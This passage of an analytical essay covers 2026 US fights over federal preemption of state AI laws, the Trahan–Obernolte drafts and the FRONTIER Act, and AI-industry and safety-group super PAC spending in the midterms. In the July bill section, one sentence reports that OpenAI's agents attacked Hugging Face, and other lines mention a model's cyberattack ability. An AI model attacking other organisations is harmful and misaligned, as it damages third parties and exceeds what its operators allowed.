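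He may well be right, but the federal government can discourage state laws it can't repeal. The following February the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a house committee without dissent, then died in the senate. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department brought lawsuits against Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Before any court had ruled on them, the state replaced the act with one that EPIC considers much weaker.

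The alliance had therefore kept Congress from taking away the states' power to regulate AI, but state laws were still vulnerable. There was also still no federal safety law, which a vote to delete a clause could not have created.

### The offer from Trahan and Obernolte

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California who had supported the moratorium, then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill overriding state AI laws. He found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who Bullock says was persuaded by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and its ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 4 June 2026 they released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft, to get comments before introducing a bill. Two more members from each party joined them (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). *America Needs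 One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two sponsors' article for Bloomberg Government, argued that somebody would govern AI in any case and that Congress should do it with one clear set of rules.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office sets out what safety advocates would have gained. An AI company with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to:

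- publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, including those from models it used only internally;
- report a critical safety incident to CAISI, the federal testing body, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if anyone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- hire a licensed outside auditor to check that it was following its framework and that the framework was good enough.

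Companies that broke these rules could be fined up to $1 million a day. The draft also authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than ordinary civil servants get.

In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It used "development" to mean what a company does before it deploys a model, such as choosing what to train it for, changing its weights and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced their general laws, and the right to sue under common law would have remained.

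Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", thought the federal rules were clearly better than the state ones. He points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework that contains very little information, and that California has no realistic way to make the company do better. The draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum standard. Illinois requires audits, but the companies choose and pay the auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could refuse to license auditors who are too lenient.

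Bullock nevertheless judged the draft "net-negative as written" because he thought the preemption was too broad. Some commentators believed it would displace only the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If that were certain, he wrote, an overwhelming majority of the safety community would probably stop opposing the draft, as would other critics such as child-safety advocates. But no existing preemption law uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no precedent, and he expected judges to read it more broadly. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's own office accepted that the draft would also reach a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, and parts of another on watermarks for AI-generated content.

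### The advertisements against Trahan

Brad Carson, ARI's president, called the draft a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He complained that it turned what should have been a floor for AI regulation into a ceiling. ARI also ran advertisements in Massachusetts. According to Leicht, they linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, didn't discuss the draft's safety rules, and in one case ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

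Leicht presents the campaign as a response to the draft, but Roll Call reports that it began earlier the same week, before Trahan and Obernolte had published anything. ARI was evidently trying to deter Trahan from the deal, or at least to make it politically damaging for her. Viewers had no published text to check the advertisements' claims against.

The advertisements did not mention that the draft expressly preserved state laws on the use of AI. Erin Houchin, one of the draft's Republican supporters, said that states would still be able to protect children. Bullock's doubts about the wording give ARI a partial defence. If a court read "development" broadly, the clause might have blocked a state from regulating how a company trains a chatbot that talks to children.

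Many others disliked the draft too. Bullock called it a compromise in the truest sense, "which means that everyone hates it". Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition among industry, civil society and labour groups. The House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft as inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

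Sacha Haworth of Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the trade was "for nothing in return". The draft did offer audits, fines and a better-funded regulator, but those provisions mostly addressed the concerns of people who worry about catastrophe. Unions would have got a rule that employers must admit when AI contributed to a mass layoff, and child-safety groups would have got no new protections. Both would have given up some future state laws in exchange for something that safety advocates wanted.

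### Blocking and trading

Leicht published his essay the month after the draft appeared. He argues that the alliance was very good at stopping a bad law but almost incapable of accepting a decent one, because most of its members would never accept preemption in exchange for a narrow set of AI safety rules. The safety groups therefore couldn't take such a deal without breaking with the people who had helped them win in 2025.

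This is a coalition cost, a loss of allies or of freedom to bargain that comes from how a group won an earlier fight. It can arise even if everyone behaved sensibly. In 2025 the safety groups had no reason to distinguish between kinds of preemption, because Congress was considering only one kind, blocking state laws without replacing them. "Stop preemption" was a clear demand that everyone in the alliance could repeat. By June 2026 "preemption" also covered a three-year bar on certain state laws in exchange for federal audits, and it could have covered the still narrower swap that Bullock wanted.

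To this extent the alliance was conflationary, like the group that signed the 2023 extinction statement. Some populists meant that Washington should never overrule a state, while some safety advocates meant that it shouldn't do so without offering something in return. They could ignore the difference until somebody offered a concession. Public messages then make it harder to change course, since a group that has shown voters a vigil for dead children can't easily announce that three years of preemption is a fair trade for audits.

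Leicht also worries about the next legislator who cares deeply about AI safety and is willing to make hard trades, but disagrees with the alliance about privacy, copyright or technology regulation in general. This person has just seen Trahan offer safety advocates more than any other federal bill had, and a leading safety group run advertisements against her. Leicht fears that such people will keep their ideas to themselves. He also wonders how many possible co-sponsors the safety groups scared away from the draft, though he doesn't name any.

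He writes that he "liked the draft", but concedes that it was very unlikely to pass whatever the safety groups did. He also thinks each of the alliance's choices was reasonable. It bothers him, though, that the safety community had staked so much on one strategy, and he would like to see new organisations that are free to make different deals.

There is only weak evidence for Leicht's fear about deterrence. The ads didn't deter Trahan, who introduced a revised bill with Obernolte seven weeks after the draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the same six sponsors who had released the draft in June, so none of them had withdrawn. No new sponsors had joined by September. That fits Leicht's theory, but it could also be because neither party's leaders appeared to be backing the bill.

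### The reasons for holding out

Critics of the draft mostly defended state laws. Fiefia, the Utah Republican, told a panel in Washington on 1 December that states are "laboratories of democracy", which can try out rules that Congress may later copy. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Bullock's finding that the draft took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53 supports his first point. Butler of EPIC told the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them.

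In a 16 June letter about the clause, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". A company could benefit without winning every case, because a small state with a limited legal budget might drop a law rather than spend years defending it. Colorado had similarly rewritten its act before a judge ruled.

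Leicht also thinks the alliance expects its bargaining position to improve with time, as more states pass laws, more voters care about AI, and Congress has to offer better terms. The groups' own statements focus on the bills' faults and don't state this belief, but it is plausible, because companies have more reason to want a single national standard as the number of state laws grows. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the trade group's own assumptions, but if technology companies believe anything like it, they should be willing to concede much more for preemption than the draft required.

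Loyalty to allies is another reason to refuse, although the safety groups seem not to have argued this in public either. A union that helped to defeat the moratorium might not help again if safety advocates then traded away state laws for their own benefit. Leicht attributes a version of this argument to his opponents. In his account, they believe that Democrats will write the country's technology laws, and that no Democrat can build a majority against labour, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion all at once.

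People who think only drastic measures will work, such as an international halt to the most advanced AI development, have less to lose here. Someone who joined the alliance over deepfakes or jobs may not want a halt or understand why anyone does. An advocate who needs legislators to grasp the danger of superintelligence could reasonably place little value on allies who talk about something else.

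### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much a safety advocate's decision about whether to support a deal depends on these judgements. All the numbers are invented and represent the value of each outcome to the advocate.

Suppose the deal is worth 6 and is sure to pass if she accepts it. If she holds out, she gets a better law worth 9 with probability *p*, and otherwise keeps the existing state laws, worth 3. The expected value of holding out is 9*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 6*p*. This is greater than 6 only when *p* is greater than 1/2, so she should hold out only if a better law is more likely than not.

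If she would lose allies worth 2 in later fights by accepting, the deal is worth only 4, and she should hold out when the chance of a better law is above 1/6. Suppose instead that she would lose no allies by accepting, but would lose 1 in goodwill among legislators by holding out, whether or not a better law passes. Holding out is then worth 2 + 6*p*, and she should do it only when the chance is above 2/3.

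| Assumption | Value of accepting | Value of holding out | Hold out if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on allies or goodwill | 6 | 3 + 6*p* | 1/2 |
| Accepting loses allies worth 2 | 4 | 3 + 6*p* | 1/6 |
| Holding out costs 1 in goodwill | 6 | 2 + 6*p* | 2/3 |
| Both | 4 | 2 + 6*p* | 1/3 |

Two advocates could agree that a better law has a 40 per cent chance and still disagree about whether to take a deal now. The one who worries about losing the unions would hold out, and the one who worries about scaring off the next legislator like Trahan would accept. Leicht and the groups he criticises differ in much this way, and nobody has measured how many allies advocates would lose by taking the deal or how much goodwill they would lose by refusing it.

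They also disagree about what the deal and the state laws are worth. Bullock thought the June draft would leave the country worse off than the state laws did, so in this example it is worth less than 3, and holding out is right even if no better law ever comes. But if lawsuits and White House pressure reduced the value of the state laws from 3 to 1, holding out would be worth 1 + 8*p*, and it would be right only if the chance of a better law exceeded 5/8.

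Assuming that the deal passes strongly favors those who wanted to accept it. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers didn't expect the draft to get through the House, or even out of committee. Suppose it would pass with probability *q*, and that the state laws would remain if it failed. With no effects on allies or goodwill, accepting is worth 3 + 3*q*, and she should hold out whenever *p* is above *q*/2. If the draft had a one in five chance of passing, a one in ten chance of something better would make holding out as good as accepting.

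Leicht agrees that the draft was probably doomed, so he can't say that the safety groups gave up a law. He therefore relies heavily on goodwill. If their refusal reduced goodwill by 1, the chance of a better law would need to be about 27 per cent, instead of 10, to justify it.

The example also treats a good law in 2028 as equal to one in 2026. Bullock would prefer the earlier law because he thinks AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years and possibly within two, and a competent regulator takes a long time to build. Eight days after the draft appeared, the Trump administration used its export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Whether or not the danger justified this, the government was improvising with a law Congress had written for other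 purposes.

### The July bill

In July, Trahan and Obernolte split up the draft and moved its safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office shows how much the rules had changed.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Any that specifically regulate the development of AI models | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
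| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditors for companies with over $500 million in revenue | Yearly audits for large developers, and continuous assessment for the very largest |
| Emergency powers | None | Commerce may restrict a model for 45 days provisionally, or 90 days after a full finding |
| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report a breach of federal AI law | No protection |

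The bill also explicitly preserved state laws protecting minors. This was much closer to the narrow swap that Bullock had said most safety advocates would accept, and several responded more favorably. Trahan's office gathered their reactions in *What They're Saying*. Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin of Encode thought it was meaningfully better than the draft but still had important problems, and Leicht considered it "actually worth going for". The office had reason to choose the most favorable remarks, but Bullock had opposed the draft a few weeks earlier, so his change of mind is some evidence that the bill had improved.

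ARI was less enthusiastic, but it had dropped the tone of the advertisements. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed the revisions but said serious problems remained. State laws would lapse at once, while the federal system of auditors would take years to set up. The preemption had no end date. The bill would also let a company decide whether a dangerous model's benefits justified releasing it, although the government could step in afterwards.

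Most of these complaints are about terms. A negotiator could address the first complaint by keeping state laws in force until the auditors are ready, as AVERI, an AI auditing institute, also suggested. This counts against Leicht's claim that the alliance can't trade, at least for its safety groups. It is less clear that the unions or populists would follow them.

The new version entirely dropped the June draft's whistleblower section. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the section the best-designed part of that draft and its removal a loss. An employee could still report a danger to the government but would have no new protection against being sacked. Bullock, however, had thought the section added little to existing state law.

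The bill improved after ARI took its hard line, but that may not be why it improved. The sponsors had published a discussion draft to hear objections, and Trahan's office had already signalled that it might fix some of the faults Bullock found. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face in July, which one of the bill's supporters cited as a reason to act. Trahan might have made the same changes if the same groups had objected privately and run no advertisements.

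### The bargain after the election

On 3 November Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen days later Trahan released a summary of another version of the FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law and override only weaker ones. Carson had demanded something very close to this in June, when he objected to a ceiling on state protections.

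The safety groups' patience looks well judged so far. In less than six months the proposal went from suspending most state laws on AI development to leaving the strictest ones in force. The election probably did more to change it than the advertisements did, but the groups' belief that time was on their side was partly a bet on elections.

The proposal has improved, but it has not become law. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. By the end of November, Trahan hadn't released the full text of her new version, and the panel on 1 December was still arguing about whether Congress should override the states at all. Fiefia attacked a three-year clause there, which was the term in the June draft, but ARI had found no time limit in the July bill. If Congress doesn't pass a bill before its term ends in early January, the bill lapses, and Trahan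 would have to introduce hers again.

Floor preemption also removes most of what the industry stood to gain. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, says companies want one harmonised standard they can follow in all fifty states. Under a floor they would have to obey both the federal law and any stricter state law, so they would seem to have little reason to lobby for it. Obernolte might not vote for it either, given how long he has worked for preemption. Senate Democrats are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need, and President Trump, whose officials want a "minimally burdensome national standard", could veto whatever passes. In the terms of the worked example, holding out now offers a larger prize but possibly a smaller chance of winning it.

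States are likely to be active on AI legislation. Democrats gained six governorships and full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress. Fiefia, who unseated a sitting state senator in June, plans to reintroduce his bill in the Utah legislature's coming session.

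## What election spending did for each side

The safety groups and the AI industry both spent heavily to influence the November 2026 election, which left the safety groups in a stronger position in Congress. Donors who pay for advertisements against one legislator usually hope to scare many others, but the advertisements may instead attract money from the other side and make the target famous.

The AI industry took its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars to punish candidates who favoured rules it opposed and reward allies in both parties. White (2026) recalls in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake claimed credit almost immediately when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat that year. It mattered less whether the claim was true than whether other legislators believed it.

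### Two networks and their donors

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. It meant to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose those who seemed likely to slow AI down, according to The Washington Post's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (2025). Its backers also wanted to end the argument over whether AI might overpower humanity. Public First followed some months later to counter Leading the Future's influence, Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

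The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. On the other side, Scripps News found that Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the Public First network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. HR NEWS (2026) describes how each network divides its work.

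| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide and Fairshake spokesman | Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one |
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
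| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Aim | Light regulation under one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no override of state laws without adequate federal ones |

Carson also runs ARI, the group that advertised against Lori Trahan's bill.

In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but NDTV Profit describes that sum as committed. The difference matters because Brockman later backed out of a planned $25 million gift.

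Sledge says Anthropic stipulated that Public First's nonprofit could not spend the company's donation on elections, so it is inaccurate to say that Anthropic bought the network's campaign advertisements. Still, by covering the nonprofit's other work, the donation could free other donors' money for campaigns. Outsiders can't easily check whether it did, because Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors.

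The two networks disagree less about policy than their advertisements suggest. A July article on Rep. Lieu's website points out that both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online. They differ most over preemption, though their positions on it aren't complete opposites.

### Which side started it

When Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026, it said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines". WYSU (2026) quotes the company's warning that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations that opposed more regulation. On this account, Public First was a defence against opponents who had already started spending.

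Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI legislation. He thought none of this would necessarily have happened without Anthropic's efforts to advance those laws.

Both accounts can be true, since Anthropic entered the fight over state laws before Leading the Future existed, and Leading the Future was the first to spend on elections. But Kovacevich's version treats very mild advocacy as provocation. In 2024 Anthropic asked California to weaken SB 1047, then gave the amended bill lukewarm approval. If that was enough to provoke a $100 million super PAC, advocates would have had to ask for almost nothing to avoid one.

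### The race in Manhattan

Alex Bores worked in the technology industry for nearly a decade before entering the New York State Assembly. There he sponsored the RAISE Act, a safety law for advanced AI that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. He then ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. The seat is safely Democratic, so the June 2026 primary would in effect choose Nadler's successor.

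Leading the Future picked Bores as its first target. By 19 February it had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic committee had responded with $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The two sides had spent $2.55 million by the time they shared their private polls with Transformer for *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Only Public First's poll put Bores ahead.

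The spending then accelerated. Later in the race, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $4.17 million against Bores and $5.5 million for him, from three committees. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* lists individual entries totaling about $3.65 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC for 15 to 18 June alone. Several of those entries are for identical amounts, so they may be repeated purchases or include some double counting. Think Big's entries against Bores for the same days total about $71,000.

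Published totals for the race range from $21 million to nearly $28 million, mainly because they include different committees.

- Think Big spent a little over $8 million against Bores, and the tallies agree on this.
- Public First's network spent about $13.2 million for him, in totals based on federal election filings that HR NEWS relays. Adding Think Big's money gives roughly the $21.3 million that Sledge found for the two networks together.
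- You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, two committees that Transformer also labels "pro-safety", bring the support for Bores to nearly $19 million, the figure in Arizona Capitol Times (2026).
- The Verge gives $27.83 million for the whole industry. This presumably includes smaller or later spending, such as that of Guardrails Alliance, a new group with backing from unions and technology workers.

NDTV Profit and Stan both say Public First spent $15 million, more than the filings-based total. The difference may come from later reports or from costs that total leaves out. By any of these figures, AI groups spent much more to elect Bores than to defeat him.

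Bores lost to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, who won about 39 per cent of the vote to Bores's 35. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came a distant third. Lasher had the support of Hochul, Nadler and Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York City who put $10 million into supporting him. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you".

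### What legislators could learn from Bores

Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing a candidate, and he lost. This looks like a success, but the group didn't celebrate. Vlasto responded to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) only by promising to keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

Nathan Calvin of Encode thought this silence showed that the group knew it hadn't caused the defeat. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. The silence is weak evidence, since a group with a worsening reputation has other reasons not to gloat. The rise in the polls is more interesting, but Bores was also campaigning, and millions of dollars of advertising supported him in the same months, so nobody can say how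 much of the rise came from the backlash.

Leicht says Lasher had been the presumptive nominee from the start. If so, perhaps neither network changed the result. Kovacevich also judged that both had failed, because Public First wanted to boast that it had elected a champion of AI regulation, and Leading the Future got a winner who promised to regulate AI anyway.

Kovacevich thinks such spending is partly a message to other politicians. Leading the Future was warning them that anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry would become a target, while Public First was promising them its help. The message from New York was mixed. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centres, and no AI group had spent heavily against him. A cautious legislator might conclude that it's safe to vote for an AI safety law but dangerous to be the person most associated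 with it.

Before the vote, Bores (2026) wrote in *The Nation* that his victory would prove a candidate could withstand the spending. By the same reasoning, his defeat should be slight evidence that one could not. After losing, he said the race had shown that AI was no longer a minor issue in politics, which is a different claim and an easier one to defend.

### Leicht's warning and the case for fighting back

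Leicht thinks concentrated spending defeats itself. Each network wants to prove its money works, so one network's endorsement gives the other a reason to intervene in the same district. The contest becomes expensive and attracts attention, and the side with less money can often do enough damage to spoil the other's investment. He also thinks closely connected safety groups are easy for opponents to describe and raise money against.

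He also worries that politicians will avoid the subject. He writes that congressional leaders were encouraging members to take no stand on AI, and that some candidates were refusing to engage with AI policy. Early donors were also unhappy because they felt their money had gone into an escalating fight that mostly enriched campaign consultants.

New York supports the first half of Leicht's argument better than the second. Spending rose from $1.1 million in February to more than $20 million by late June as each side responded to the other. But it is hard to believe that $8 million cancelled out $19 million when Bloomberg spent $10 million and the state's leading Democrats had endorsed the winner. Leicht names no politician who dropped the subject, and in November dozens of Democrats won on anti-technology platforms, according to NDTV Profit. However, many of them were attacking data centres,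 which a candidate can do without taking any position on how companies should test dangerous models. Leicht may therefore still be right about the narrower issue he cares about.

Leicht also reports that campaign operatives reply that the escalation was unavoidable, or at least better than letting Leading the Future gain Fairshake's reputation for ending the careers of people its donors dislike.

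This reply is stronger than it first looks. If Lasher was the favourite, Bores would probably have lost even if Public First had stayed out, and Leading the Future could have claimed credit for his defeat, just as Fairshake had done with Sherrod Brown's. Legislators in other states would have seen the author of a state safety law lose after a million dollars or more of unanswered advertisements, and would have concluded that sponsoring such a law was politically dangerous. Instead, even people who follow these races closely can't agree on who beat him. That confusion may have been the most useful result of Public First's spending in New York, though it cost at least $13 million.

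Leicht says the argument applied only to 2026. Employees of AI companies are about to become very rich when their firms go public, and he wants them to fund many separate groups with different politics, so that no opponent can attack all of them at once. He expects some critics to answer that only a single well-funded effort can win, and responds that money adds little once voters care about an issue, as safety advocates themselves argued when they predicted that Leading the Future would fail.

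The attack on Bores seems to have provoked more people than it deterred. Guardrails Alliance launched in June, shortly before the primary, with the stated aim of countering industry groups like Leading the Future. After the vote, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped his second $25 million donation, NDTV Profit reports. Ron Conway, the investor who had reportedly lobbied against SB 1047 and was the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself in October. That month Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. By the end of the campaign, Public First had reported spending more than the network it was founded to oppose.

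### November's results and what win rates hide

By its own count, Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and backed 48, of whom at least 41 won. Two of its races, including a close Senate contest in Mississippi, were still undecided when NDTV Profit published its tally.

These totals are larger than the $79 million that Stan says AI super PACs spent on 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' own figures probably include money left out of such a count. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race, and Public First gave $3 million to another committee supporting Scott Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

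Eighty-five per cent of Leading the Future's candidates won, against 59 per cent of Public First's. These rates are very weak evidence of which network had more influence, since a committee can raise its success rate by giving money to candidates who would win anyway. If 40 of a network's 48 candidates each had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the other eight had an even chance, the network could expect 42 wins (38 plus four) without spending anything. These odds are invented, but they produce a win rate of about 88 per cent, close to Leading the Future's actual result.

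White illustrates this with Fairshake, which advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent in 2026. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Sherrod Brown, whose defeat Fairshake had claimed as a win two years earlier, returned to the Senate after crypto groups spent $64 million trying to keep him out.

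Spending on a seat that one party always wins can be worthwhile if it comes early enough to affect the primary, which may be the only real contest. Primary voters in these districts often know little about the candidates. Leading the Future helped three Republicans win such primaries in March, two in Texas and one in North Carolina, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). It did less well in that month's Democratic primaries in Illinois, where Fortune (2026) found that the AI and crypto industries "spent big and lost often".

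Candidates who win with a donor's help may not do what the donor wants. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future had helped in Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation and won the governorship. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, now says AI "could also destroy our kids" and wants federal guardrails. Representative Jimmy Panetta of California, who got nearly $600,000, takes a position closer to his supporters'. Votes on a bill would be the safest measure of influence, but Congress had not yet held any.

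Some of Public First's winning candidates already had records on AI policy. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, won a House seat after making his support for AI regulation central to his campaign. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won in California. Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly survived a primary in North Carolina with more than $1.6 million in support from Public First. Her primary is probably the most likely case of the money making a difference, though she also had the usual advantages of an incumbent.

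Three legislators who wrote important state AI laws ran for Congress, and two of them will serve there. Their success will disappoint anyone who hoped Bores's defeat would end the careers of legislators like him. But Leading the Future doesn't need a friendly majority to stop new laws, since a few well-placed allies can be enough. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Supporters of new laws must also win over the House and the president.

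### The retreat from the general election

Both networks spent a combined $50.7 million on the primaries, by Sledge's count, but were much more careful afterwards. According to his analysis, published five days before the vote, only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. In the underlying figures, given by HR NEWS, Public First had spent $1.1 million on the general election by 26 October, all of it within the previous few days. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million and still had $34 million in the bank.

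Leading the Future's biggest loss was in South Carolina, where its Republican committee and Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to the network, spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, although Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points. The network also spent more than $500,000 each on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost.

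Sledge's sources attribute the retreat to fear. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors campaign finance, said the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres and AI systems that nobody had asked for. Fear may well explain Leading the Future's caution, but it explains Public First's less well, because a group that wanted stricter rules had no obvious reason to hide from voters who wanted them too.

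Leading the Future may have been saving money as well as avoiding embarrassment. According to UA.News, it considered primaries a better place to make candidates known and to shape their views on AI. A few million dollars has a large effect in a primary but very little in a general election in which Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent and says it will be active again in 2028.

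### Whether AI has become a party issue

Voters cared about AI more in November than earlier polling had suggested. In June the research firm Blue Rose ranked it 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had grown faster than any other's. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 per cent of voters in the NBC exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. The two polls measure different things, because a voter can call several issues major in an exit poll but has to choose between them in a ranking.

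If issues become partisan as more people care about them, this rise should have pushed the parties apart. The clearest gap is over data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 76 per cent of Democrats, 67 per cent of independents and 52 per cent of Republicans opposed building one in their community. The 24-point gap between the parties is large, but most people in both oppose a local data centre, so the issue isn't polarised in the way that abortion or gun control is.

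In the exit poll in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most people who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so at least for them, the issue didn't outweigh party loyalty.

The August survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after allowing for party, ideology and background. It reports only an association. Opposition to data centres may have moved some voters towards the Democrats, or people who already meant to vote Democratic may have picked up the opinion from their candidates, who had made data centres a theme.

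Politicians are further apart on data centres than voters are, but not on AI in general. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, but the party averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. This suggests that in 2026 a legislator's party was still a poor guide to her views on AI safety. It doesn't mean that members agree, because an average can hide a split within a party.

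Some Republicans moved towards the Democratic position as the election approached. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had said his state would be the epicentre of AI development, then announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres, but he still lost. President Trump kept insisting that communities without data centres would end up "backwards and poor". If Republicans in Congress have to choose between him and their own voters, the gap between the parties could widen or nearly vanish, depending on their choice.

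The national swing to the Democrats makes all these results hard to interpret. Most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost, including several backed by Public First. Whether they wanted stricter or looser AI laws, Republicans faced voters who were angry about the cost of living, corruption and the president. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI boosters, but this doesn't show that their views on AI hurt them, because boosters may have been just as common among Republicans who kept their seats.

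A national swing between parties doesn't explain the result of a race between two members of the same party. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, a fellow Democrat who beat him. But one race can't show whether AI had much to do with the result. A better test would compare candidates with different AI records in similar districts, after subtracting the swing expected in each district.

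The safety groups also played only a small part in the swing. Newsweek says Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, more than twice Public First's budget. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but others had largely paid for that victory, often for reasons that had more to do with electricity bills than with runaway AI.

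### What the press called them

Before 2026, journalists usually described AI safety advocates as researchers, worried philanthropists or members of an odd movement. After Public First entered the campaign, many described one half of the AI industry fighting the other. Rogelberg's article called the Manhattan primary a "proxy war" between Anthropic and OpenAI, and Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) used the same phrase. Scripps News called Public First Action "a second A.I.-aligned super PAC". HR NEWS wrote that the contest was not "industry versus the people", because both sides had commercial interests.

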